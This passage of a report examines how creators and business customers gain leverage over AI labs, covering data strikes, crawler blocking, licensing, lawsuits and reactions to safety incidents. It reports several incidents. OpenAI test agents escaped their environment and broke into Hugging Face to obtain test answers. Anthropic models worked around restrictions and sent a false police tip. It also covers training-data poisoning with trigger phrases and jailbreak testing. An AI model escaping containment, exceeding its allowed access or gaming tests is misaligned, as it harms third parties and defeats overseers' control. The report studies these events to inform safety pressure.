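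The customers, the employees, the lawyers and the leaks all reached Altman within about three days, so the timing cannot show which mattered most. He may also have wanted stronger terms all along. *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (Axios, 2026), published before the deal, reported that he already objected to mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Most plausibly, critics identified the missing clause, while staff and customers made adding it urgent. The employees probably counted for more, because OpenAI could replace 200,000 subscribers more easily than a group of its leading researchers. The new clauses did not satisfy every employee. Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on hardware at OpenAI, resigned days later, saying that surveillance and lethal autonomy had "deserved more deliberation than they got" (The Decoder, 2026).

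The amendment was also cheap. The Pentagon had just lost one supplier, said it had never intended to spy on Americans, and agreed to the new wording within days. If the extra negotiation took $100,000 worth of lawyers' and executives' time, OpenAI would have recovered that by keeping, for a year, about 560 subscribers who would otherwise have left. Giving up the contract, as many of the protesters wanted, could have cost OpenAI up to $150 million in profit, and Altman stood by the deal.

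## Can creators gain influence by withholding their work?

AI labs train their models on books, articles, pictures and recordings, often without asking the people who made them. If those people could withhold their work, they might be able to demand something in exchange for it, even if they have never paid a lab.

### The theory of data leverage

*Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes the power the public has over technology companies because it produces the data their products depend on. People can use this power in three ways. In a data strike, they withhold data or delete what they have already given. In data poisoning, they supply false or harmful data to make the product work less well. In "conscious data contribution", they give their data to a competitor they prefer, much as people in a buycott buy from a company they want to support.

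Withholding data is usually legal, but deleting it achieves little unless the company also retrains the models that learned from it. Poisoning can work with very little data, but it is deceptive and sometimes illegal, and the company's engineers may find a defense. If they learn to detect and discard the poisoned data, poisoning has the same effect as withholding it.

Later research made poisoning look more powerful. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 documents planted in training data could make a model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase. The number needed was about the same for small models as for models twenty times larger. But poisoning is a strange way to push for safer AI, because it makes the model less reliable for everyone who uses it. Vincent and colleagues warn that it could harm systems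 that support medical decisions or block hate speech.

### Why one writer's absence hardly matters

Each extra page of training data improves a model less than the one before. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, estimated that the part of a language model's prediction error caused by limited data is

B / D^β

where D is the number of tokens in the training data, B is a constant, and β is about 0.28. If creators withdraw a share f of the data, this part of the error is multiplied by (1 − f)^−0.28. The table applies this to a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta used for its Llama 3 models in 2024.

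| Work withdrawn | Increase in the error caused by limited data |
|---|---|
| One author's ten novels (about 1.3 million tokens) | 0.000002% |
| 5% of all the data | 1.4% |
| 25% | 8% |
| 50% | 21% |

Giving data to a small competitor can have a much larger effect than withholding it from a large lab. A developer with one billion tokens would cut this part of its error by 18% if it received another billion. Losing the same billion would raise this part of a large lab's error by 0.002%. The small developer would still need computing power and customers before it could threaten the large lab.

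The formula treats all text as equally useful, so it understates the value of a rare collection. A publisher may own most of the good writing on a branch of medicine, and a model trained without it could be noticeably worse on that subject. Vincent and colleagues similarly argue that strikers could spoil film recommendations for a single genre without affecting other genres.

News publishers have another advantage. A model's training cannot include this morning's events, so a chatbot has to fetch a page to answer questions about them, and the publisher can refuse each time. This kind of fetching grew by about 33% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while visits to collect training data fell by about 15%, according to measurements by TollBit, a company that helps websites charge AI companies, reported in TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*.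 Fresh information is already worth money to OpenAI, which pays for hints about when pages have changed, according to the chief executive of the network company Cloudflare (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*).

### Asking crawlers to stay away

Labs collect web pages with crawlers, which are programs that visit and copy pages. A website can use a file called robots.txt to ask specific crawlers, such as the one that gathers training data for OpenAI, GPTBot, not to copy its pages. But the file can't prevent them from doing so.

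The best-known study of these requests is *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 audit by Longpre and colleagues of the websites behind three large training datasets. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a stricter system, recounts the audit's finding that restrictions on AI crawlers covered almost none of the tokens in those datasets in April 2023, but more than 5% a year later, including over a quarter of the tokens from the most actively maintained sites.

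Popular websites are still the most likely to block AI crawlers. In August and September 2025, 25.2% of the thousand most popular sites fully blocked GPTBot in robots.txt, compared with 10.6% of the top million, according to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*. Ordinary sites rarely opt out of AI training. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million sites in five European countries in October 2026 and found opt-out rates from 0.7% in Germany to 3.8% in the Czech Republic. The true rates are probably higher, because the lists of sites came from a crawler that some sites block. In Slovakia, where Lawenda could check, the list missed about a third of the opt-outs.

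Many of those site owners never decided to opt out. Lawenda traced 78% of the Czech opt-outs to the default settings of companies that host shops and websites. When a company opted its customers out automatically, 60% to 95% of their sites stayed opted out, but when owners had to switch the setting on themselves, at most 2.1% did. Anyone organizing a data strike would therefore do better to persuade one hosting company than thousands of individual site owners.

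AI crawlers do not always obey robots.txt. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) found that 13.26% of their requests in the second quarter of 2025 went to pages that robots.txt disallowed, up from about 3.3%. PPC Land reported that in Europe in 2026, three AI crawlers, including the one ChatGPT uses to fetch pages for its users, reached forbidden pages on nearly half the sites that had named them in robots.txt. TollBit profits when websites worry about this, and it counts every such visit as a breach, regardless of what the crawler's owner has promised. In December 2025, OpenAI stopped promising that ChatGPT's page fetcher would obey robots.txt, on the grounds that a person had asked for the page.

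Blocking AI crawlers can also hurt the publisher. Researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers who did so lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (2026).

The public may also lose out, because reputable news sites refuse AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared the two groups in *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025). According to Lawenda, they found that 60% of the reputable sites with a robots.txt file asked at least one AI crawler to stay away, compared with 9% of the misinformation sites. If labs obey these requests and do not correct for the imbalance, their models will learn from a less accurate sample of the news.

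### Blocking them

A network company can enforce a site owner's refusal to admit AI crawlers. Cloudflare handles traffic for more than 20% of the web and can reject crawlers' requests before they reach its customers' sites. In July 2025 it began blocking AI crawlers by default on new sites.

This stops crawlers that identify themselves. Digiday, citing TollBit's data, reported that others pretend to be human visitors and that many of them are impossible to tell apart from real ones. In 2025, Cloudflare removed the AI search company Perplexity from its list of trusted crawlers after finding that Perplexity had used disguised crawlers.

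Google posed a harder problem, because it uses the same crawler for its search engine and its AI products. A publisher who blocked that crawler would disappear from Google's search results. Britain's competition regulator, quoted in Cloudflare's *Google's AI advantage*, concluded that publishers "have no realistic option" but to let Google crawl their sites.

Cloudflare tried to change this in 2026 by acting for all its customers at once. In July, Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules* announced that from September 15 any customer who blocked AI training would also block crawlers that combined training with search, including those of Google, Apple and Microsoft. In August, Cloudflare said a company could keep its access if it obeyed requests not to train, let sites opt out of AI summaries, showed them which pages it had made available for training, and demonstrated that refusing did not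 harm their search results.

The full block did not happen, and on September 15 Cloudflare announced a "shared model" with Apple, Google and Microsoft that lets sites refuse AI training and still appear in search (Cloudflare, *Have it both ways*, 2026). *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google and Apple honor these refusals, but that Microsoft's Bing did not yet support them in robots.txt. It is hard to say how much Google gave up, because it had let sites opt out of Gemini training since 2023.

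Publishers won a clearer concession through the British regulator. On June 3, 2026, the regulator imposed a binding rule on Google's treatment of publishers, and Google began testing a switch that removes a site from its AI summaries. In February, a Google executive had called building such an opt-out a major engineering project.

### Charging for access

Cloudflare also tried to let publishers charge crawlers instead of only blocking them. Under Pay Per Crawl, which it opened to a small group in July 2025, a crawler that requested a page received a "payment required" error and a price. If the crawler's owner agreed to pay, the crawler requested the page again and received it, and Cloudflare collected the money for the publisher.

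A flat charge for each visit is a poor measure of what a page is worth, because a lab that copies a page once might use it in a million answers or in none. A year later, *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies* (Campbell, 2026) reported that Cloudflare was replacing this charge with Pay Per Use, in which AI companies report when they have used a publisher's work and Cloudflare bills them. Pay Per Use was still being tested in the autumn. Publishers are paid only for the uses that AI companies report, so they have to trust the companies being billed to report every use.

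Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is a standard that lets websites state their licensing terms in a form that software can read. It launched in September 2025 with support from Reddit, Yahoo and Medium. A site might ask for credit, a subscription, a fee each time a crawler visits or a fee each time a model uses the work in an answer. A collective negotiates for its members, much as music royalty societies do for songwriters. RSL cannot stop a crawler by itself, and no major lab had agreed to honor it when it launched. But it may help publishers in court, because a lab that copied a page with a posted price can hardly argue that no license was available.

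### Changing the pictures themselves

Artists usually have to show their work in public to sell it, so some alter the image files instead of hiding them. Two free tools from Ben Zhao's laboratory at the University of Chicago make small changes that people barely notice. Glaze (2023) disguises an artist's style, so that a model trained on the pictures imitates a different one. Nightshade (2024) poisons pictures so that a model trained on them learns the wrong appearance for a subject, for example that dogs look like cats. In the laboratory's tests, fewer than 100 poisoned pictures could spoil the results for a given subject in a leading image model of the time.

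Other researchers soon found ways around Glaze and Nightshade. Hönig and colleagues (2024) showed that simple processing, such as adding noise to a picture and then enlarging it with AI, removed enough of Glaze's protection for a model to copy the style. In 2025 a system called LightShed identified pictures treated with Nightshade 99.98% of the time and could remove the poison. Artists are at a permanent disadvantage because anyone who has downloaded a picture can wait for a better removal tool, and the artist can no longer change that copy.

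### What withholding has won

Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that publishers and AI companies have signed more than 50 agreements since 2023. They credit blocking, which they say made content scarce and gave publishers bargaining power. But they work for Cloudflare, which sells the blocking, and they don't compare publishers who blocked with publishers who didn't. Many of the agreements also followed lawsuits or the threat of them. Even Weiss and colleagues think licensing is unlikely to replace all the income publishers are losing as fewer readers reach their sites.

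Even the largest content deals are small relative to a lab's sales. News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI was worth more than $250 million over five years, according to The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns. That is about $50 million a year, or 0.1% of OpenAI's sales at their late-2026 rate. OpenAI evidently had something to lose without News Corp's articles, but the price was low enough that it could pay without changing its plans.

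Deals also weaken the publishers who hold out. Many newspapers report the same events, and copyright protects their wording but not the facts, so a lab may need only a few of them. The fewer publishers willing to sell, the more a lab will offer the next one. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that some news sites blocked the popular AI crawlers except the one run by a company that had bought a license. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 and licensed its articles to Amazon in 2025. When withholding ends in deals like these, it helps the labs that can afford to pay, which may not be the careful ones.

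### What lawsuits and strikes have won

The biggest payment came from a lawsuit. In July 2026 a federal judge gave final approval to a settlement in which Anthropic will pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, for using pirated copies. Claimants had come forward for about 91% of the more than 482,000 books, according to the Associated Press article *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Reuters reported that the settlement is the largest known in a US copyright case and that the judge rejected arguments that it was too small.

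The authors had much more leverage than any group of subscribers. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that someone deliberately infringes. For 482,000 books, damages could have reached about $72 billion, which could have ruined Anthropic when it agreed to settle for $1.5 billion in 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was earning as much as the settlement in revenue about every eight days.

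But the case also showed how little authors can withhold. In 2025 the judge then in charge, William Alsup, had ruled that training a model on copyrighted books was lawful but downloading them from pirate sites was not. He also allowed Anthropic to buy printed books and scan them. Under that ruling, a lab can train on any printed book sold to the public by buying one copy. Two days later another judge ruled for Meta in a similar case, but said the authors had made the wrong arguments and that training without permission would often be illegal if it flooded the market with competing works. Neither ruling binds other courts, where dozens of cases have followed.

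Hollywood's unions withheld labor instead of finished work. The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023. Under its contract with the studios, AI cannot be credited as a writer, and studios cannot force writers to use it and must tell them when material they are given is AI-generated. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for 118 days and won rules on consent and pay when a studio makes a digital copy of a performer. Video game performers won similar protections in 2025 after striking for almost a year.

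All of these agreements bind studios and game companies, which buy or use AI, rather than labs. The writers and studios could not agree on whether the writers' scripts may be used for training, so the contract only reserves the Guild's right to object. Both 2023 contracts expired in mid-2026, which reopened their AI terms to negotiation.

### Refusing AI-made products

Some creators and their audiences refuse to use AI tools or buy what others make with them. In August 2024 Procreate, which makes a popular drawing app, promised its customers never to add generative AI. Most of those customers are artists, so the promise probably cost it little money.

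In April 2025 Luis von Ahn, chief executive of the language-learning company Duolingo, announced that it would be "AI-first" and would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could do. Users filled its social media pages with complaints, and some deleted the app. Within a month von Ahn wrote that he did not expect AI to replace the company's employees. Daily users were still 40% higher in the second quarter than a year earlier, but this growth was at the bottom of the company's forecast, and von Ahn told investors that the backlash was partly responsible.

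Duolingo kept using AI, so the labs that supply it had no reason to notice the protest. Coca-Cola made another AI-generated Christmas advertisement in 2025 after critics mocked the one it made in 2024. If such a protest did persuade a company to cancel its AI contract, the lab would lose a customer without being told to do anything differently. The protesters also object to the use of AI in creative work, so safety testing would not satisfy them.

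One protest by creators did change what a lab allowed. When OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 in September 2025, copyright owners had to ask OpenAI to exclude their characters. Film studios, talent agencies and SAG-AFTRA objected, and within days Sam Altman promised owners more control. In October, OpenAI also strengthened its protections against copying people's faces and voices, after Sora 2 had generated videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent. The creators won these changes through publicity and the risk of lawsuits rather than by withholding work, since OpenAI already had the footage it needed.

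### What a lab can use instead

Withholding work affects only what a lab has not yet collected. Labs already hold years of copied pages, and a publisher who blocks them today cannot remove its old articles from a finished model. A government can sometimes force a company to delete a model. Vincent and colleagues cite a 2021 case in which the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete its customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them.

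Labs can also produce their own material. A model can write practice problems in mathematics or programming, attempt them, and learn from the solutions that a computer confirms are correct. This works less well in subjects where software can't check the answers. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that models trained repeatedly on other models' output got steadily worse, but in later experiments, keeping human writing in the training data largely prevented this. Human writing therefore remains valuable, though older writing is enough for many purposes.

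Customers' conversations are another substitute for withheld work. Since autumn 2025 Anthropic has trained on consumers' chats unless they opt out, and OpenAI has a similar setting. Opting out is a data strike that takes less than a minute and is free. A very large number of subscribers would have to do it to affect a model, and most of the chatbot users in Zou's survey did not know whether the company behind their assistant trained on what they typed.

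### Why creators have asked for pay and not for safety

Creators have mostly demanded consent, credit and money, because those are what they lose when a lab copies their work. An illustrator whose clients switch to an image generator needs to replace the lost income right away. The illustrator would also benefit greatly from protection against an AI-assisted biological attack, but no more than anyone else would.

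The law also encourages creators to seek payment and protections for themselves rather than safety commitments from AI labs. In a copyright case, a court can award an author damages for copying, but it will not order a lab to test its models for dangerous abilities. American labor law requires employers to bargain over pay and working conditions, so a union can insist on rules about digital replicas much more easily than on rules about AI research. A newspaper's managers would have to explain to shareholders why they had accepted a lower fee in exchange for a benefit to the whole world.

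The protections for faces and voices in Sora come closest to a safety measure, because they help people who may never use the product. The actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt have supported a much broader demand, signing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely. The signatories did not threaten to withhold anything from the labs.

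Publishers could make that threat when they negotiate a license. A deal like News Corp's pays enough each year to fund five of the $10 million safety tests discussed earlier, so a group of large publishers could offer to take a fifth less if the lab paid for one test and published the results. The lab would spend no more than before, but the publishers would give up that income, and any publisher outside the group could still sell to the lab at full price.

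## Do organisations drop a lab after a safety failure?

A business's threat to leave a lab over safety is more convincing if other businesses have already left for that reason. Customers have had several occasions to do so: the board crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, two scandals over xAI's chatbot Grok in 2025 and 2026, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, and Anthropic's admission that October that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites.

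### How to tell whether customers left

Complaints in the first week after a safety failure are weak evidence that the lab will lose business, because a customer can complain loudly and then renew. It would be better evidence if a named customer paused its use, renegotiated its contract or left, especially if the lab's sales then fell. Customers who pay by use can leave within a month, but those on annual contracts may take six months or more. Other causes of a fall in sales, such as a rival's new model or a price cut, also have to be ruled out.

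The most regularly published figures come from Ramp, a US company that handles corporate cards and bills. Its index gives the share of businesses on its system that pay each lab in a given month. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, puts the sample at more than 85,000 businesses and says that any positive payment counts. The index does not measure how much a business uses a lab's products or spends on them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026). A company that cut its spending on OpenAI by 90% would still count as a customer.

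A rough way to estimate the damage from a scandal is

effect ≈ (change in the lab's share) − (change in a rival's share)

where the rival's change stands in for what would have happened anyway. This exaggerates the damage if customers leave one lab for the other, because each of them then counts twice. It can also understate the damage if the rival has a scandal of its own, as Anthropic did in 2026.

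### OpenAI's board crisis

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board did not mention a dispute about safety, though many outsiders suspected one. Holmes, Gardizy and colleagues report in *OpenAI's Customers Consider Defecting to Anthropic, Microsoft, Google* that more than 100 OpenAI customers contacted Anthropic that weekend. Others approached Google and the AI developer Cohere, and Amazon set up a team to answer their questions.

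Wahba (2023), in *What OpenAI customers should do amid potential staff mutiny*, described the danger to customers as a loss of service. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees were threatening to quit unless Altman, whom the board had removed, returned. Without them, the company might have struggled to keep its products running. The bank Morgan Stanley had planned its move to Microsoft's services well before the crisis, so the move was not a response to it. For customers worried about losing service, the best outcome was Altman's return, which happened within five days.

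Few of the inquiries can have led to large defections. The Information reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue reached $3.4 billion in June 2024, about twice its level in late 2023. Anthropic had fewer than 1% of the businesses in Ramp's index as customers in mid-2023, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026). Its share did not reach 7% until March 2025, after rising 3.6 points in one month, according to Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*. By then 16 months had passed since the crisis, and Anthropic had just released a much better coding model. Some of the 100 customers may have opened a small account with Anthropic as a backup and kept OpenAI as their main supplier, but there are no published figures on what they did.

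### Grok's scandals and xAI's government contracts

On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on Elon Musk's social network X. xAI removed the posts and apologized. On July 14, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, the same ceiling it gave Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Officials had presumably chosen the suppliers before the posts appeared, but they did not delay the announcement.

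Wired reported that the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for civilian agencies, had been preparing a deal with xAI and dropped it after the posts. In late August, Wired obtained an email in which a GSA official told staff that the White House wanted Grok back on the list of available products "ASAP". In September the GSA announced that each agency could have Grok for 18 months for 42 cents.

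This is the clearest case of a buyer punishing a lab over its model's output, and the punishment lasted less than three months. The buyer's motive is uncertain, though. Musk had fallen out publicly with President Trump in June 2025, which may have made it easier for officials to drop his company, and the two men were on better terms by September.

The second scandal began in late December 2025, when X users started asking Grok to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, 2026, and Malaysia and the Philippines soon did the same. xAI restricted edits to pictures of real people, X promised further safeguards, and all three countries had lifted their blocks by early February.

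Two days after Indonesia blocked Grok, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that it would soon run on the Pentagon's networks, and in February the Pentagon agreed to use it in classified systems. A coalition of advocacy groups asked the White House budget office to stop federal agencies from using Grok, but the office did not.

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines used legal powers, rather than their position as customers, to block a product for everyone in their territory, whether or not the government had paid for it. Their threat was therefore larger than canceling any contract would have been, and the condition for lifting the block was fairly clear. The United States, which was a customer and could have withheld a contract, bought more of the product instead.

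Businesses did not visibly punish xAI either. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* describes xAI's gain of 0.94 percentage points in July 2026 as its fastest since July 2025, which implies that July 2025, the month of the antisemitic posts, was one of its best. xAI released a new model, Grok 4, the day after the posts, and this probably explains that month's growth. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 6.3% of businesses in the index were paying the company, now called SpaceXAI, by October 2026. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, calls it the fastest-growing software company in Ramp's data.

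xAI might have grown faster without the scandals. A company that ruled out Grok in January 2026 and had never paid for it would not appear in these figures as a lost customer. Since xAI had so few business customers to lose, most of the damage would have taken this form.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI. The company had deliberately reduced some of the safeguards on two models to test how well they could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already buy, and the other was unreleased. The models found a previously unknown flaw in OpenAI's own systems, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Bet on Open AI After OpenAI's Own Hack* (2026).

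Modal Labs, which rents out computing power, confirmed that OpenAI's agents had also hacked one of its customers, Axios reported in *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents and was examining about 50 petabytes of data, according to posttoday's *OpenAI แจ้งกว่า 100 องค์กร ตรวจสอบปม AI Agent แฮ็ก-ลอบทำงาน* (2026).

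Advisers to large companies did not tell them to drop OpenAI. Dennis Xu of the research firm Gartner told CIO Dive, "Don't panic, focus on basic security hygiene." He pointed out that ordinary users cannot switch off the safeguards that OpenAI had switched off for its test. He suggested that companies with important OpenAI partnerships use them to press for more details of the attack. Those details would help the customers defend themselves, but asking for them does not require OpenAI to test its models differently.

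Technology resellers saw a similar reaction among their clients. *OpenAI Hugging Face Hack Shows Autonomous Threats Are 'No Longer Theoretical'* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Chris Cagnazzi of the reseller Presidio, who said that such events lead many clients to decide "We have to do something now". They wanted better control over the agents in their own offices. Cagnazzi expected this to bring in business, so he had a reason to exaggerate the demand, but he did not describe anyone leaving OpenAI.

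The bank Capital One joined an alliance of more than 35 companies that formed within days of the attack to build open-source security tools. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, also joined, so membership is hardly a boycott. Few businesses turned to open-weight models either. According to Ramp, the share of AI-buying businesses that used platforms offering them was 6.1% in July and 6.4% in August.

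No named customer is publicly known to have paused its use of OpenAI, renegotiated its contract or left because of the attack. That is only weak evidence that none did, since companies seldom announce such decisions. Ramp's figures provide a second check:

| Share of businesses paying in 2026 | June | July | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 39.5% | 39.7% | 39.8% | 40.6% | 40.6% |
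| Anthropic | 42.4% | 43.5% | 43.8% | 43.7% | 44.8% |
| xAI | 3.1% | 4.0% | not given | 4.1% | 6.3% |

The June and September figures come from subtracting the change Ramp reported for the following month, so later revisions could make them slightly wrong.

OpenAI admitted responsibility on July 21. A business that canceled the next day would probably still have made a payment in July, so August was the first month that could show departures. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that OpenAI's share rose by only 0.09 points that month. But Anthropic's growth slowed too, from 1.1 points to 0.34, and Ramp found that businesses in general were adopting AI more slowly. In September OpenAI gained about 0.8 points, more than in July and August combined.

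From July to October, OpenAI's share rose by 0.9 points and that of Anthropic, its main rival, by 1.3. The estimated effect of the attack is the difference, −0.4 points, or about 340 of the 85,000 businesses. Even this small loss probably has other causes, because Anthropic had been gaining on OpenAI faster before the attack, by more than two points a month in the year to April.

The most likely reason is that customers liked GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. It accounted for about a quarter of the OpenAI tokens that businesses bought through Ramp's token management product. According to a press report quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI's annualized revenue had risen by 35% partway through the third quarter because of the model's launch in July. Price cuts by both labs that summer make the spending figures harder to interpret, and the six-month mark does not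 come until January 2027.

Customers who wanted a more careful lab also had trouble finding one. On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached companies during testing, according to SC Media UK's *OpenAI-Hugging Face*. Anthropic said its models had used an internet connection left open by mistake rather than breaking out, and that the newest one stopped once it recognized that the systems were real. That might reassure a security chief, but it is a weak reason to move a company's work from OpenAI to Anthropic.

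OpenAI changed its practices anyway. It paused some of its training for two weeks and announced new security protocols (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). In July, AI executives publicly demanded details of the attack (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). In early August, two OpenAI researchers gave a detailed account at a security conference, including the message board that the agents had built to help one another (SiliconANGLE, *New details on OpenAI/Hugging Face attack emerge*, 2026). The pause went well beyond anything that customers are known to have requested, so regulators, staff or alarm within OpenAI probably did more to bring it about.

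### Anthropic's October disclosures

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, in most cases by working around a restriction. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. One of its models sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

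Anthropic's share of businesses in Ramp's index rose by 1.1 points that month, while OpenAI's stayed flat. Spending on Anthropic's tokens grew by 0.5%, against 2.1% for OpenAI's, but the slower growth is weak evidence of protest. Kharazian found that the average price of a million tokens fell by 21% over the month, and xAI was competing hard for the same customers. These figures cover about three weeks after the disclosure, and the three-month mark has not yet arrived.

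Some of the websites belonged to federal agencies, which probably gave those agencies more reason to react than other customers had. But their later purchases cannot show what they thought of the disclosures, because the president had ordered them in February to stop using Anthropic's products over an unrelated dispute.

### When the buyer's own data is at risk

Organisations have acted much faster when they thought their own information was at risk. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that nearly matched the best American ones, and its chatbot became the most downloaded free app in the United States. The app sent users' data to servers in China, and security researchers found that anyone on the internet could access one of the company's databases, which included chat histories.

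Within about two weeks, Italy's privacy regulator had ordered DeepSeek to stop handling Italians' data, and Taiwan, Australia and several South Korean ministries had barred the chatbot from government devices. Texas and New York did the same for state employees. Companies moved as quickly, and the security firm Netskope told Bloomberg that 52% of its customers were blocking the service completely.

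DeepSeek is also an unusually good test of which dangers buyers care about. Researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful requests on R1, using techniques designed to bypass its safeguards, and it complied with all of them. This weakness mainly endangered people other than the buyers. Microsoft and Amazon still began offering R1 on their own clouds within days of its release, because anyone could download the model and run it without sending data to China. Many organizations thus rejected DeepSeek's own service, which threatened their data, but could still buy access to the model with weak safeguards from their usual suppliers.

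The comparison with the Hugging Face attack is still unfair. DeepSeek was Chinese, and many of the governments that banned it already distrusted Chinese technology. It was also new, so most organizations could block it before anyone depended on it, whereas dropping OpenAI would have meant replacing software already built around its models.

After employees leaked confidential source code by pasting it into ChatGPT in 2023, Samsung banned such tools from company devices, even though OpenAI had not made a mistake.

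The complaints about data retention with Anthropic's Fable 5 are a milder case. Anthropic had warned users that it had to keep their data for 30 days. Kharazian, quoted by Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*, blamed the model's disappointing sales on its price and on this requirement, which came from regulators. Fable cost about twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, so price alone might explain most of this. Keeping records also helps a lab investigate misuse, so customers who avoid a model because it retains data protect themselves but leave the public somewhat less safe.

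But buyers do not punish every threat to their data. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours. Anthropic confirmed that the intrusion had exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no conversations, and said Cathedral had exaggerated the risk. Anthropic's share of businesses still rose that month. Buyers probably react more strongly to threats to themselves, but only when the loss is serious and they can avoid it without giving up much.

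### Penalties that the figures would miss

A protest large enough to matter to a lab might not show in Ramp's index. If 200 businesses had left OpenAI over the attack, its share would have fallen by 0.24 points, and new customers arriving at the usual rate could have hidden the drop within a month.

Spending cuts are even easier to miss, because a few businesses provide most of the money. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses, or 850 in a sample of 85,000, account for 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic receive from companies on Ramp. If those 850 all spent the same amount and 50 of them halved their OpenAI budgets, OpenAI would lose about 2.4% of its revenue from the sample without any change in its share of customers.

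Contracts delay customers' response to a safety failure. Suppose 4% of a lab's customers decide on the day of a scandal not to renew, and their annual contracts end evenly through the year. After three months, only 1% of all customers will have left. By the time the rest leave, the lab will have released new models and changed its prices, and few people will connect the departures with the scandal. A customer may also not want to explain its decision, particularly if it hopes to use the lab again or has obtained a discount for staying.

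A cautious business may also keep its first supplier and add another. The index shows this as a gain for the second lab and no change for the first, even if the business moves half its work. Kharazian, in *Anthropic's breakout month*, found in early 2026 that 16% of businesses paid both OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 8% a year earlier.

The share of businesses paying both labs has since risen further. In October, 44.8% of businesses paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, a total of 85.4%, but only 56.8% paid for any AI. At least 28.6% must have paid both, which is about half of the businesses that bought AI. Some of the increase may come from a change in how Ramp counts, since both labs' shares jumped by nearly seven points between April and May. The minimum was already 28.4% in August, so the growth came mostly before customers could have responded to the July attack. Kharazian attributes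 the overlap to different teams preferring different models, or to companies trying a second supplier before choosing one.

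## What safety terms can a business put in its contract?

A business that is unlikely to leave a lab after a scandal can still set conditions before it signs, when the lab wants the sale and the business has not yet built anything around the lab's models. Labs' contracts already include many promises about customers' data but almost none about severe risks to the public.

### From questionnaire to renewal

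Large companies usually begin with a security questionnaire, a long list of questions for the supplier. Many use a standard one, such as the Cloud Security Alliance's, which gained a version for AI in 2025. Suppose a bank plans to spend $5 million a year with a lab for three years. It could add a question about severe risk at every step:

| Step | What buyers usually ask | What the bank could add |
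|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Who can read our data? May we see your latest audit report? | Which outside groups tested your newest model for help with biological and computer attacks, and how long did they have? |
| Trial | Does the model do our work accurately? | May our security staff try to get around its safeguards? |
| Contract | Price, data use, liability | Promises about testing and incidents, and a right to leave |
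| Use | Reports of outages and data leaks | Reports of serious incidents anywhere in the company |
| Renewal | A bigger discount | What did you fix after the last tests? |

A good answer to a questionnaire does not bind the lab. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement for business customers, the contract overrides anything the two sides said earlier, and any terms on the buyer's purchase order are void. But the order form that both sides sign takes priority over OpenAI's standard terms, and most later changes to those terms do not affect it. The bank should therefore put its safety terms in the order form.

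### What SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 cover

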